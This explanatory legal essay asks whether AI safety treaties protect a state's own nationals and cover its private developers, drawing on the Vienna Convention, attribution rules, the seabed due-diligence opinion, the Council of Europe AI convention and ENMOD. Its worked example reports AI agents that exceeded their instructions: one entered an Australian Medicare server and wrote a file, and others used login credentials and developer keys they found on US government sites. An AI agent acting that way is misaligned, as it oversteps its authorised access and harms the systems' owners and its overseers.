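# Whether AI safety treaties bind a state toward its own nationals and its own developers

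## The question, and how a treaty that does not answer it is read

An AI safety treaty is a legally binding agreement between states to limit or supervise artificial intelligence (AI) systems that could do serious harm. States have so far adopted one convention on AI, through the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries, and researchers have published drafts of stricter ones. The typical clause begins "Each Party shall". A party is a state or international organisation for which the treaty is in force, so a government that has only signed is not yet a party. The rest of the clause can leave open whose people the party must protect and whether its duty extends to the private companies that build AI on its territory. A government could then ratify the treaty and argue that it owes nothing to its own citizens, or that the treaty does not cover its domestic developers.

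Governments and courts have already argued over this question in disputes about weapons, nuclear power stations, prisoners of war and genocide. The general rules they use for treaties also apply to AI treaties.

### One developer, victims on both sides of a border

On 19 June 2026 an AI agent belonging to OpenAI, the US company that makes ChatGPT, got into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. (An agent is a model that carries out many-step tasks by itself, using tools such as a web browser.) According to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026), Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the agent had opened public and non-public files, though apparently no personal information. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline from emails that the government later tabled in parliament. OpenAI was using the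 agent internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health body. On the Medicare server it read parts of internal program files and wrote a small test file. OpenAI's security team had documented the intrusion by 12 August and emailed the responsible agency on 10 September.

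That same summer, OpenAI agents went beyond their instructions on US federal websites. An Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026), described agents that found developer keys at the Department of Education and others that posted public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission elsewhere on the internet. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's systems carried out unexpected activity on US govt websites* adds that an agent used login credentials it had found online to fetch public data from the Census Bureau. Transluce, a firm that evaluates AI systems, also reported a failed attempt to hack the Education Department, but OpenAI has not confirmed it. OpenAI maintains that none of the American incidents was a breach, and the agencies found no sign that non-public information had leaked.

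The Australian case is more serious. For a treaty lawyer, the more interesting difference is that the victim was foreign to the United States in the Australian case and American in the Washington case, while the developer was American in both.

Suppose that the United States and Australia had both joined an AI safety treaty before June 2026. The date matters, because a treaty does not normally bind a party for events before its entry into force. Suppose too that the treaty's definition of a dangerous system covers OpenAI's agents, which is generous, since nobody has reported an injured person in any of these cases. What would the treaty have required of the United States? That depends on the wording, and two sample clauses will serve to the end:

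(A) "Each Party shall not develop or deploy dangerous AI systems."

(B) "Each Party shall protect persons from dangerous AI systems."

Neither clause mentions nationality or companies, which leaves three questions. The first is whether the clauses protect Australians, Americans, or both. The second is whether they cover only the US government's conduct or OpenAI's too. The third is who has standing to bring a claim before a court or treaty body.

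People often confuse whether a clause covers the conduct with whether a state has standing to complain about it, but the two questions can have different answers. Australia clearly has standing over its own Medicare portal, yet it would lose if the clause did not cover OpenAI's conduct. The clause might also fully protect Americans even though no foreign government had lost anything it could complain about. A foreign complaint about the Census Bureau incident would need to rest on a duty owed to all parties, which any party may invoke even when none of its own people has been harmed.

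### The rules of reading

The rules for interpreting treaties are in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969. The United States signed it but never ratified it. That makes little difference here, because the International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states, treats the Convention's rules of interpretation as customary law. LegaCarta's *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* notes that custom binds states that have not joined the Convention. Better drafting would not remove the need for such rules. Dörr and Schmalenbach's *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (2012) starts its commentary on the main rule from the premise that no one can write a legal text that never raises a doubt about its scope.

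Under Article 31, the main rule, an interpreter reads the terms in good faith, by their ordinary meaning, in their context and in the light of the treaty's object and purpose. Context includes the preamble, the annexes and any agreement that all the parties made when they concluded the treaty. The interpreter also takes account of later agreements between the parties, later practice that shows their agreement on a meaning, and other relevant rules of international law that apply between them. A word has a special meaning only if someone establishes that the parties intended it.

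The key word in clause B is "persons". Its ordinary meaning is human beings, and perhaps companies, regardless of nationality. But an interpreter must also consider the context, which would include the preamble, and a preamble devoted to "risks that cross borders" might favor reading "persons" as people abroad.

Under Article 32, an interpreter may use the negotiating record, meaning the drafts and debates behind the text, as a secondary aid to confirm the meaning reached under Article 31. The interpreter may use the record to determine the meaning only where Article 31 leaves the text ambiguous or obscure, or leads to a result that is manifestly absurd or unreasonable. A delegate's remark during negotiations that "this is about foreign victims" therefore has little weight if the text is clear, but could decide the case if it is not. Much of the argument in real disputes is about whether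 the text is unclear enough for the record to be used in this way.

Unless a different intention appears, a treaty is "binding upon each party in respect of its entire territory" under Article 29, so a government that ratifies an AI treaty cannot exempt the region where its laboratories are. The article establishes where the duty applies, but not who benefits from it. For example, a treaty on the immunity of foreign consuls applies across each party's whole territory but gives the local population no immunity.

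Under Articles 26 and 27, a party must carry out the treaty in good faith and "may not invoke the provisions of its internal law as justification" for failing to do so. A US administration could not answer Australia by saying that Congress had never given it the power to inspect AI laboratories. A state legislature's contrary law would not excuse a breach either. A United Nations drafting paper on the parallel rule in the law of state responsibility extends that rule to all laws and regulations within a state, whatever authority made them and at whatever level. Government policy would not be an excuse either. President Trump told reporters in September 2026 that the country was not going to be "putting on brakes", the Los Angeles Times reported, and a government that took that position under a treaty requiring brakes would be in breach. But Article 27 only rules out excuses for a breach and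 does not help determine whether the duty covers Americans, or OpenAI, in the first place.

### When a company's conduct counts as the state's own

A state acts through people. Milanovic (2020) defines attribution as the operation by which the conduct of certain people counts in law as the state's, so that the state can be held responsible for it. The standard rules are in the *Draft Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), written by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts. Courts constantly rely on the Articles, although they are not a treaty, and Milanovic notes that they apply by default across the specialised branches of international law. They would therefore apply to an AI treaty that had no attribution rule of its own.

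Four of them matter for AI companies.

| Article | Conduct that counts as the state's own | OpenAI's agents in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Acts of a state organ, from a ministry down to a local authority | OpenAI is a private company |
| 5 | Acts of a body that domestic law empowers to exercise governmental authority, when it acts in that capacity | Research on medical spending is not an exercise of governmental authority |
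| 8 | Acts on the state's instructions, or under its direction or control | No press account mentions a government order |
| 11 | Acts that the state later acknowledges and adopts as its own | Washington has adopted none of them |

The law could in theory have made a state responsible for the conduct of all its nationals and every company incorporated under its law. The Commission rejected that, partly to limit responsibility to conduct that engages the state as an organisation and partly to respect the autonomy of people acting on their own account. The exceptions are narrow. Control under Article 8 must extend to the particular operation, so owning shares in an AI company would not be enough, and Article 11 requires more than approval of the conduct.

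On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of large AI companies signed a voluntary commitment on internal controls and audits. In *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, Görgen (2026) wrote that this had made self-regulation state policy. That may be fair as political commentary, but it makes no difference under the law of attribution, because a president who endorses companies' self-regulation has not adopted a particular intrusion into an Australian server as an act of the United States.

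Under clause A, the party must not "develop or deploy", and the party here is the United States, but OpenAI developed and ran the agent. Read literally, the clause therefore gives Australia no claim over the Medicare portal and gives nobody a claim over the Census Bureau. If a federal agency had built and run the same agent, Article 4 would have attributed the conduct to the United States. The United States would then have breached the clause in both cases, because the clause bans the activity regardless of the victims' nationality.

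A court would hesitate to read "develop" in a ban on dangerous AI as "develop or allow others to develop". Under Article 31, a treaty's purpose helps interpret the terms the parties chose, and it stretches ordinary English to say that a government develops whatever a company builds within its borders. There is some force to the objection that a ban which leaves out private companies is close to pointless, given who builds the systems, but negotiators who want to cover those companies can add "or permit" to the text.

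### What a duty to protect demands

Clause B is different because it calls for protection, and most threats come from someone other than the protector. It refers to "dangerous AI systems" without specifying whose, so the words fit a system run by OpenAI as well as one run by the Pentagon. Under the 2001 Articles, an omission can be a wrongful act just as an action can. The breach here would be the United States' own failure to take protective steps, so nobody would have to attribute OpenAI's conduct to the United States.

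The best-known judicial answer to the question of how much protection is enough concerns deep-seabed mining. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a private company may mine the ocean floor beyond national waters only if a state sponsors it, and Article 139 gives sponsoring states a "responsibility to ensure" that the company obeys the rules. According to a case note from the American Society of International Law (ASIL), the small Pacific states of Nauru and Tonga were sponsoring Nauru Ocean Resources Inc. and Tonga Offshore Mining Ltd., respectively. The International Seabed Authority, which administers mining in those waters, had begun to consider the two applications when both states asked it to defer them. Liability could have been ruinous for a country of Nauru's size, and in 2010 Nauru had the question of its possible liability put to the Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International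 Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS).

The Chamber held in ITLOS's *Responsibilities and Obligations of States with Respect to Activities in the Area* (2011) that the duty to "ensure" compliance is a duty of due diligence. The state must make its best efforts to secure the company's compliance, but it does not guarantee the result, so a violation by the company does not automatically put the state in breach. The state must pass laws and regulations, back them with administrative measures and enforce them. A contract between the state and the company cannot replace these steps. Riskier activities require more diligence, and measures that were once sufficient may become insufficient as scientific knowledge grows. A state that has met these requirements is not liable even if damage occurs.

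The Chamber also separated this duty from others that bind the sponsoring state directly. The Tribunal's press release, ITLOS (2011), lists among them applying best environmental practices and providing recourse for compensation. It also describes a more specific due diligence duty to make sure the company carries out an environmental impact assessment. The Tribunal later took the same approach to fishing. In *Request for Advisory Opinion by SRFC*, a case brought by a West African fisheries commission, it held that a flag state must take the necessary measures, including enforcement, to make its vessels comply with coastal states' laws.

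If a court read "protect" in clause B this way, the agent's entry into the Medicare portal would not by itself prove that the United States had broken the treaty. The court would look at whether the government had already required tests before companies ran agents without safeguards on the open internet, and whether it had required prompt notice to victims. OpenAI sent its first email about four weeks after its own record of the intrusion. If the government had required both, and enforced the rules with inspectors and penalties, the United States might well have met its duty even though the agent got in. Görgen describes the White House text as a voluntary commitment under which no public authority receives the audit reports. That looks much weaker, for much the same reason that the Chamber did not accept contracts alone.

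The analogy is limited because the law of the sea sets out detailed rules for mining companies, and the duty to "ensure" refers to those rules. Clause B has no such rules, and its verb is "protect". A government could argue that hardening websites and warning the public is enough protection, and that it can choose its own method, including whether to regulate developers at all. Clause B therefore may extend to a private developer, but this is uncertain. The seabed opinion also concerns conduct in a place that belongs to no state, so it does not help determine whether a duty to protect covers people at home.

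### Two readings of the same silence

There are two serious positions on the remaining point, whether "persons" includes a party's own nationals. We can call them the wide reading and the narrow reading.

Lawyers who prefer the wide reading begin with the text, where "persons" means everyone. Treaty drafters can use narrower terms, such as "aliens" or "nationals of another Party", so when they choose the most general word available, a court should assume that they meant it. These lawyers then turn to territory. A treaty binds a party first across its own territory, where nearly everyone is the party's own national. The party also has its police, courts and regulators there, so a duty to protect people is most natural and easiest to perform there. It would be odd to hold that the United States must protect a pensioner in Perth from a San Francisco laboratory but need not protect the laboratory's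 neighbours, and anyone who defends that reading should point to words in the treaty that support it.

The wide reading also fits how AI risk works. Hindustan Times reported that one OpenAI review had examined both the American and the Australian incidents. The same company ran the agents, and the same kinds of safeguard would have restrained them whichever country's server they were about to access, so nobody can regulate an agent's misbehaviour abroad separately from its misbehaviour at home.

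The narrow reading treats a treaty as an exchange of promises in which each state bargains for what it wants from the others. Australia has plain reasons to want American AI kept off Australian servers, but no obvious reason to bargain for the safety of the US Census Bureau. On this view, the natural purpose of a treaty is to prevent harm that crosses borders, and the interpreter should read general words with that purpose in mind.

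The narrow reading draws much of its strength from history. For a long time international law protected individuals from a state only if they were foreigners there. Under diplomatic protection, when one state injured another's national, the national's own government could treat the injury as an injury to itself and bring a claim. A person injured by his own government had no foreign government to bring a claim for him, so his only recourse was to his domestic courts. The rule that domestic law is no excuse developed partly in such claims, and the United Nations drafting paper quotes a 1930 arbitration that framed it as a rule about wrongs done to another sovereign's subject. The League of Nations conference of that year took up state responsibility under the title of damage to "the Person or Property of Foreigners". The International Law Commission's first rapporteur on the subject produced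 six reports between 1956 and 1961, which dealt mainly with injuries to aliens. Human rights treaties departed from this default expressly, by promising rights to everyone within a state's territory or jurisdiction. A lawyer on the narrow side can therefore argue that states know how to bind themselves toward their own people and did not do so in clause B.

Another argument, based on sovereignty, is that a state remains free to act if the treaty's text leaves real doubt about whether it is bound. In the *Lotus* case of 1927, about a collision at sea between a French and a Turkish ship, the Permanent Court of International Justice stated that "restrictions upon the independence of States cannot therefore be presumed". How a government treats its own citizens and regulates its own industry is central to that independence.

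The argument from *Lotus* is probably the weakest of these. The Court in that case was asking whether any rule restrained Turkey at all, whereas a party to clause B has accepted a restraint and disputes only its extent. The Vienna Convention's rules of interpretation contain no presumption in favour of sovereignty. In a 2009 judgment on navigation rights between Costa Rica and Nicaragua, the International Court of Justice accepted that limits on sovereignty should not be presumed, but still refused to read a treaty clause restrictively from the outset for that reason.

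The argument from diplomatic protection is better, but diplomatic protection determined only who could complain, and the question here is whom the treaty protects. No foreign government could sue over an injured American, so the duty toward Americans might be hard to enforce, but a treaty that protects "persons" could still include them.

The narrow reading can still win on the argument from purpose. The wide reading cannot defeat that argument by appealing to absurdity, because states have concluded treaties that protect only outsiders, and such treaties are not manifestly absurd. If an AI treaty's preamble, definitions and reporting duties all concern cross-border harm, "persons" may well cover only outsiders. If they deal with public safety in general, or if the treaty obliges each party to license and inspect its domestic developers, the narrow reading has little support. A court that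 had only the words of clause B and followed Article 31 in order would start by reading "persons" as "everyone" until shown otherwise.

The choice of reading would matter less for the incidents of 2026 than for systems whose harm stays within one country. Even on the narrow reading, the United States would owe Australia diligence in supervising OpenAI. Because nobody can tell in advance whose server an agent will try to access, that diligence would also give American websites most of the same protection. But where a model decides welfare claims in one American state or runs a local power grid, and the harm stays within the country, the narrow reading leaves the state party with no duty under the treaty. Its citizens then have only the protection their own law provides.

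## The Council of Europe's AI convention: people at home are covered, private developers partly

The only AI convention that states have adopted so far protects a state's own nationals, even from harm that never crosses a border. It is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law, which opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024 but is not yet in force. Council of Europe members negotiated it with the European Union and eleven non-member states, including the United States and Australia. It is a human rights treaty, so it has more to do with biased hiring software and automated surveillance than with catastrophic accidents. The full text is in the European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025).

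### Rights borrowed from other treaties

Under Article 1, the treaty aims to make AI activities "fully consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law". Article 4 requires each party to adopt or maintain measures that keep AI activities consistent with its obligations to protect human rights under international and domestic law. Neither article lists who holds these rights, because the rights come from law outside the treaty. In the explanatory report that the Council of Europe (2024) published with the text, the drafters wrote that they did not intend to create any new human rights. Each party must instead apply its existing obligations to activities involving AI. Those obligations, and the constitutional rights that Article 4 covers through domestic law, protect the people living in the state, most of whom are its nationals.

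Article 17 requires parties to implement the treaty "without discrimination on any ground", in accordance with their human rights obligations. Neither the article nor the drafters' commentary on it limits protection by nationality. The commentary refers to the open-ended lists of forbidden grounds in existing human rights treaties, without adding to them. A government that protected only foreigners from a biased hiring model would find it very hard to justify that under Article 17.

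The rest of the text does not support the narrow reading that general words protect only people abroad. The drafters' examples of risky uses include welfare benefits, credit decisions, recruitment and policing, which mostly affect a country's own residents. Article 5 requires each party to protect "its democratic processes". The preamble opposes using AI for repression, unlawful surveillance and censorship, which governments mostly direct at their own populations.

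It is doubtful how far this treaty protects foreigners abroad. Article 4 relies on existing human rights obligations, so a person in Perth harmed by a model in San Francisco is protected only as far as American obligations extend beyond American territory. People who live near the laboratory have an easier claim. Australia would have a further problem with the Medicare intrusion, because the agent apparently reached no personal information and it is not obvious whose human right it interfered with.

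Two clauses on territory could reduce the protection at home. Article 32 lets a party specify the territories to which the treaty applies, but according to the explanatory report, leaving out part of a country without a valid reason would be incompatible with the treaty's purpose. The greater concern is Article 33, which allows a federal state to make a reservation for matters within the jurisdiction of its constituent states, if the constitution does not oblige those states to legislate. The federal government then only has to inform them of the relevant provisions, with a favourable opinion, and encourage them to act. A country normally cannot use a constituent state's law to excuse a breach, but the United States could do so for some matters if it joined with this reservation, possibly including an American state's use of a model to decide welfare claims.

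### Public bodies and their contractors

Article 3(1)(a) requires each party to apply the treaty to AI activities "undertaken by public authorities, or private actors acting on their behalf". The drafters understood "public authority" to mean any public-law body at any level, including municipalities, and any private person who exercises official authority.

*Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (Stoyanova, 2025), an analysis of the treaty's scope and drafting, matches this clause to the rules of attribution. Public authorities correspond to the state organs of Article 4 of the International Law Commission's Articles, and private actors on their behalf correspond to the delegated authority of Article 5 and the instructions or control of Article 8. Stoyanova also expects disputes about what "on their behalf" means. Under the explanatory report, the phrase includes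 companies working under a contract with a public authority and the private provision of public services. That seems broader than attribution, because a government contract alone does not normally make a firm's conduct attributable to the state. If a court followed the report, a company that ran a benefits model for a welfare agency would come under the full treaty for that work.

### What a party owes for everyone else

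Most AI developers are not working for the government most of the time. Article 3(1)(b) then requires each party only to "address risks and impacts" of their activities in a manner that conforms with the treaty's object and purpose. On signing or ratifying, each party must declare whether it will do so by applying Chapters II to VI to private actors or by taking "other appropriate measures". It may amend its declaration at any time.

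Three signatories had made this declaration by June 2026, according to the entry *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* in the Dutch government's treaty database, Overheid.nl. Norway chose to apply Chapters II to VI. The EU also chose to apply these chapters, but will do so through its AI Act, the 2024 regulation that imposes duties directly on companies. Ukraine chose "other appropriate measures".

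If a private Norwegian company built software to rank job applicants and sold it to employers in Norway, Norway would need measures to identify and reduce the software's risks, including testing before first use where appropriate. If the software significantly affected human rights, a rejected applicant would need enough information to contest the decision and a way to complain to a competent authority. Norway would not necessarily have to pass a new statute, because the treaty allows parties to "adopt or maintain" measures, and existing discrimination and data protection law might already meet many of these requirements.

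If the company were in the EU, the AI Act would regulate it. The Act lists recruitment software as high-risk, so the company would have to manage risks, keep technical documentation and design for human oversight once those duties apply. The treaty adds little to these duties, but through it the EU also makes a promise to other countries. If the EU later dropped the rules without replacing them, it would have to change its declaration or explain itself to the other parties.

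The EU's declaration is also limited to companies that sell, supply or use AI systems within the EU, wherever they are based. It includes an American company that sells its software in Paris, but arguably not a French company that builds software only for customers in Brazil. Norway's declaration refers to the activities of private actors without any such condition, so its commitment covers domestic developers more broadly.

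If the company were Ukrainian, the declaration would not specify what Ukraine would require of it. The government might pass a law, issue guidance or support a voluntary code. Ukraine would not have promised the rejected applicant information or a complaint procedure under Chapter IV. It would still have its duties under the European Convention on Human Rights, because Article 3(1)(b) forbids a party from using its choice of method to limit its other international obligations.

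Stoyanova finds the two options hard to tell apart. The explanatory report supports her on the form of the measures, since even for Chapters II to VI it lists industry agreements and other measures with no legal force among the ways to comply. But the options differ in content, because the first commits a party to act on specific subjects, such as remedies and risk management, while the second commits it only to a goal.

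The United States has not declared a method. If it ratified and chose "other appropriate measures", it would have a strong argument that it could rely on the voluntary commitment that Trump and the company heads signed in September 2026. The drafters wrote in the explanatory report that a party may use "administrative and voluntary measures" to meet this duty, which is much more permissive than the Seabed Disputes Chamber's insistence on laws and enforcement. The report states that it is not an authoritative interpretation, but Stoyanova considers that a court could use it as part of the treaty's context or as a supplementary aid.

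Washington would still have trouble meeting Article 26, which requires each party to have an independent body, with adequate powers and resources, to oversee compliance with the treaty. Article 26 is in Chapter VII, so a party cannot avoid it by declining to apply Chapters II to VI to companies. By Görgen's account, no public authority receives the audit reports under the White House text, which suggests that the commitment would not be enough by itself. The drafters also wrote that to "address" risks means more than to acknowledge them. The duty toward private developers is therefore weak, but a government that did nothing would breach it.

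### How private developers got a separate clause

The first draft, of June 2022, applied to AI activities "regardless of whether these activities are undertaken by public or private actors", as Stoyanova recounts. It also gave the people affected concrete rights, including access to records and human review of decisions. In the July 2023 draft, the negotiators removed the direct coverage of companies and most of these rights.

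They still had not agreed on the scope by December. The draft that the Council of Europe (2023) published that month contained three options:

| Option | Public authorities | Private companies |
|---|---|---|
| A | The treaty applies to all AI activities that could interfere with human rights, democracy and the rule of law | The same rule, with no distinction |
| B | The treaty applies to them and to those acting on their behalf | Each party takes "appropriate steps for the realisation of this Convention" |
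| C | Each party takes all appropriate measures, including legislation, to ensure compliance | Each party takes steps "to address progressively risks and impacts" |

Option C began with the same general rule as Option A and distinguished between public and private actors only in the chapter on implementation. The final clause makes that distinction in the article on scope, as B did, and takes the phrase "address risks and impacts" from C without the word "progressively". Dropping that word helps citizens, because a party can no longer argue that it may put the duty off. None of the three options allowed a party to choose its method by declaration, but the text that the negotiators finished in March 2024 did, as reproduced in the Council of Europe Committee of Ministers' *Draft framework convention on artificial intelligence* (2024).

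Outsiders cannot tell exactly who wanted the change, because the drafting group met in private and the negotiating committee's secretariat told Stoyanova in April 2025 that the preparatory works and individual states' positions were not public. Civil society groups blamed the involvement of states such as the United States for weaker safeguards. That is plausible, but the published drafts do not prove it. The drafts would matter more to a court than the motives behind them. The negotiators twice had draft wording that covered companies on equal terms, and both times they chose something else. Under Article 32 of the Vienna Convention, that history would count against reading equal coverage into an ambiguous clause.

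The Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, made up of members of national parliaments, was unhappy with the result. Its rapporteur could attend the plenary meetings but not the drafting group. In *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, Ævarsdóttir (2024) complained that the group settled the scope at the last stage and left the plenary no time for meaningful debate. In its draft opinion, her committee regretted that the treaty "does not cover to an equal extent public and private actors" and called the separate treatment of companies "a significant loophole". The committee argued that the clause made obligations harder to predict and conflicted with states' existing duty to protect people from abuses by private actors. The Assembly adopted the statement of regret, according to *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty*, a notice from CAIDP, which had campaigned for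 a stronger text. The Assembly also called on all member states to apply the treaty fully to private actors when they ratify. Norway made that commitment when it signed in September 2024.

The case for flexibility goes back to the 2020 feasibility study, which Stoyanova summarises. The study predicted that a framework convention, with broad principles and room for each state to choose its methods, would attract more states than a detailed one. It also warned that detailed rules would be premature and might obstruct innovation. The Assembly's committee partly agreed. It valued the treaty's global reach and accepted that the text had to accommodate different legal traditions. A state that joins on Ukraine's terms must at least act, report and set up oversight, whereas it would owe its citizens nothing under the treaty if it stayed out.

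This argument has some support, because Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay have all signed. But the negotiations were secret, so it cannot be known whether any of them would have refused Option A. Ratifications do not support the argument so far, because the only signatory to ratify is the EU, which already had the AI Act and did not need the flexible option. Flexibility was probably a reasonable concession for a treaty that extends beyond Europe, but no state outside Europe has ratified the convention yet.

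### Security, defence and research

The treaty has three exceptions, and they remove protection from people at home and abroad alike.

Under Article 3(2), a party need not apply the treaty to activities "related to the protection of its national security interests". The drafters made clear that this exemption applies whatever kind of body carries out the activity, so it also covers a private contractor for an intelligence agency. The activities must still comply with international law, including human rights law. The treaty covers ordinary policing where national security is not at stake, and the civilian uses of systems that also have security purposes. One of the December 2023 options would have limited the exemption to activities "necessary to protect essential national security interests". The adopted wording is much looser, and the Assembly's committee tried unsuccessfully to restore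 a necessity test.

Article 3(4) excludes national defence altogether. The drafters took the wording from the Council of Europe's Statute, which keeps defence out of the organisation's work. A citizen could not use this treaty to challenge military AI, which other international law continues to govern.

The research exception in Article 3(3) matters most for advanced AI. The treaty does not apply to research and development on systems "not yet made available for use", unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A company could therefore train a very capable model without the treaty requiring its government to do anything about the training. Once the company released the model, the treaty would in principle cover it, including its design and development, but that might be too late to address a danger that arises inside the laboratory.

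The exception probably would not cover the incident with OpenAI's agent in the Medicare case, though the line is hard to draw. The company was using the agent internally, without the safeguards of its public models, which makes it look like a system not yet available for use. But the agent was researching medical spending, which is a use of the system rather than research on it. Even if the work counted as testing, an agent that can enter government servers on the open internet has some potential to interfere with people's rights. The exception would much more easily cover a model tested on a sealed network.

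The treaty also leaves bans to each government. Under Article 16(4), a party must assess the need for a moratorium or ban on uses of AI that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, but it may decide against one. The December 2023 draft included, in brackets, a duty to set up mechanisms for such bans, but the final version does not.

### Weak supervision and a single ratification

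No international court or committee can order a party to comply. Each party must report to a Conference of the Parties within two years of joining and periodically after that, and its reports must cover what it has done about private actors. The Conference consists of government representatives and has no fixed meeting schedule. It can recommend how to interpret the treaty, and the parties should consider its recommendations in good faith but need not follow them.

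The treaty gives complainants few options. Article 29 covers any dispute between parties about the treaty's interpretation or application and does not require the complaining state to have suffered harm, so one party could raise another's treatment of its own citizens. But the article only obliges the two governments to seek a settlement by negotiation or another peaceful means of their choice, so neither can take the other to court without its agreement. Individuals have no international complaint procedure under the treaty and must rely on domestic authorities. If their case also involves a right under another human rights treaty, they may be able to use that treaty's procedures.

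None of these duties is binding yet. To take effect, the treaty needs five ratifications, at least three from member states of the Council of Europe. The Dutch database on Overheid.nl shows only one, by the EU on 15 May 2026, and the Council of Europe (2026) announced the same date. The EU is not a member state, so the treaty still needs four more, including at least three from members. A later copy of the database adds a signature by Albania in June. On 25 September 2026, Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business news site, reported that the EU was still the only party to have ratified.

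Some web pages misreport which states have ratified the treaty. An August 2025 update to *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* (Werner, 2024) lists the United Kingdom, France and Norway as having ratified it and gives 1 November 2025 as the date of entry into force. The Dutch database lists the United Kingdom and Norway only as signatories and does not list France. The treaty enters into force on the first day of the month after a three-month wait, so if four more signatories completed ratification in October 2026, it would not bind anyone until February 2027.

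Portfolio's article draws on the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh, who calls the treaty "expressive hard law", meaning that it is binding in form but so far works mainly as a signal. Governments gained a reputation for supporting human rights by signing it. Ratifying it takes a parliamentary vote and perhaps new laws, and would bring into operation the Conference of the Parties, which could scrutinise those governments.

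The United States signed the convention on the day it opened for signature but has not ratified it. For now, its only duty is a signatory's duty not to defeat the treaty's object and purpose, which does not require it to supervise OpenAI. Australia helped negotiate the treaty but is not listed as a signatory.

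## Treaties that leave out a state's own people: environmental warfare and space accidents

The Council of Europe's convention protects people at home because it is based on human rights law. Treaties about dangerous technology more often address what one state fears another will do to it, and two of them explicitly exclude a state's own people. One bans environmental warfare, and the other makes states pay for accidents with rockets and satellites.

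### Weather as a weapon, against other parties only

The Environmental Modification Convention of 1976 (ENMOD) forbids states to turn natural processes into weapons against one another. Vöneky (2020), in *Limiting the Misuse of the Environment during Peacetime and War*, traces it partly to the Vietnam War, when American forces seeded clouds over Vietnam and Laos to prolong the monsoon and flood supply routes. The treaty has 78 parties, according to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs page *Convention on the Prohibition of Military or Any Other Hostile Use*. They include the United States, Russia and China.

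Under Article I, each party agrees not to make "military or any other hostile use" of techniques that have "widespread, long-lasting or severe effects" as a means of causing destruction, damage or injury "to any other State Party". The International Committee of the Red Cross's *1976 Convention on the Prohibition of Military or Any Hostile Use* treats hostile use, such effects, and harm to another party as separate conditions that must all be met before the ban applies.

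The negotiators defined the scale of the effects in a side document called the Understandings. An effect is widespread if it covers several hundred square kilometres, long-lasting if it continues for months or about a season, and severe if it involves serious disruption or harm to "human life, natural and economic resources or other assets". Vöneky counts these definitions as part of the negotiating record, and so as a secondary aid under Article 32 of the Vienna Convention, while some scholars she cites place them in the treaty's context under Article 31. Neither view changes the position of a state's own people, because the definitions cover only how bad the harm must be. The phrase "human life" is not limited by nationality, but Article I separately specifies who must suffer the harm.

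Suppose a government seeds clouds for four months over one of its own rebellious provinces and floods 600 square kilometres. The purpose is hostile, and the effects are widespread and long-lasting. If everyone who drowns is a citizen and the water stays inside the country, the government has not broken Article I, because no other state party was harmed. Vöneky, citing the German lawyer Rüdiger Wolfrum, agrees that the wording leaves out damage to the acting state's own territory. She also argues that the ban applies in civil wars, but only to uses that meet the other conditions, which a use in a purely internal war would not.

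The prohibition may still apply when the damage stays within a state's own borders, though. During the negotiations, the United Kingdom asked about a state that used such techniques on its own soil to repel an invading army. According to the United Nations report on the 1976 session, the Soviet delegation answered that the prohibition "was not connected with any territorial boundaries", and the American delegation agreed. The Americans also counted harm to another party's "military forces and civilian population" as damage to that party. If foreign aid workers had drowned in the flooded province, their governments could therefore at least have argued that the treaty was violated, even though the water never crossed a border.

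### Why the duty to prevent violations does not help

At first glance, Article IV might fill the gap. Each party must take the measures it considers necessary to ban and stop "any activity" that violates the convention, "anywhere under its jurisdiction or control". That includes the party's own territory, and "any activity" is broad enough to include a company's. The ICRC concludes that each state should pass criminal laws against the prohibited techniques, and those laws would bind private persons.

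But Article IV only requires a party to prevent violations, and Article I determines what counts as a violation. If a private weather-modification company set out to flood a neighbouring party's farmland on a large scale, its home state would have to stop it. If the same company flooded a valley in its own country, the convention would not prohibit the flooding, so Article IV would not apply. The word "anywhere" expands where a party must act without changing which victims the convention covers.

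The negotiators did not expect Article IV to add much. The American delegation said the article was meant for implementing the treaty in each state's domestic law where needed, and India thought it inessential and would have made it optional. According to the Conference of the Committee on Disarmament's *Final Record of the Seven Hundred and Twenty-Sixth Meeting* (1976), the Soviet delegate Likhatchev stressed that each state was free to choose how to carry out the treaty.

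ENMOD also illustrates the difference between coverage and standing. Under Article V, any party with reason to believe that another is in breach may complain to the UN Security Council, even if it has not been harmed. This standing is broad on paper, but a permanent member of the Council can veto action against itself. No party could complain on behalf of the drowned province, however, because there would be no breach.

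### How the phrase got into the treaty

The first Soviet draft, in 1974, would have had parties promise "never under any circumstances" to resort to environmental warfare, without specifying a victim. The identical drafts that the United States and the Soviet Union tabled in August 1975 limited the ban to harm to other parties. Vöneky notes that the negotiators borrowed much of ENMOD's structure and wording from the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. That treaty's central ban applies regardless of whose people the weapons would hurt.

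Much of the recorded argument over the phrase was about states outside the treaty. The Netherlands, Iran, Japan, Egypt, Yugoslavia and Mexico wanted the ban to protect all states. The Soviet delegation replied that the treaty would then protect non-parties while leaving them free to attack its parties, so they would have no reason to join. Canada, Mongolia and Bulgaria took the same side, and India liked the stress on reciprocity.

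Some delegations also wanted to protect harmless uses. Canada did not want the wording on damage to stop a state from protecting itself or its forces against environmental hazards. Likhatchev told the Conference of the Committee on Disarmament that the formula did not cover techniques that were neither hostile nor designed to cause damage, even when armed forces used them, for example during manoeuvres or to help the national economy.

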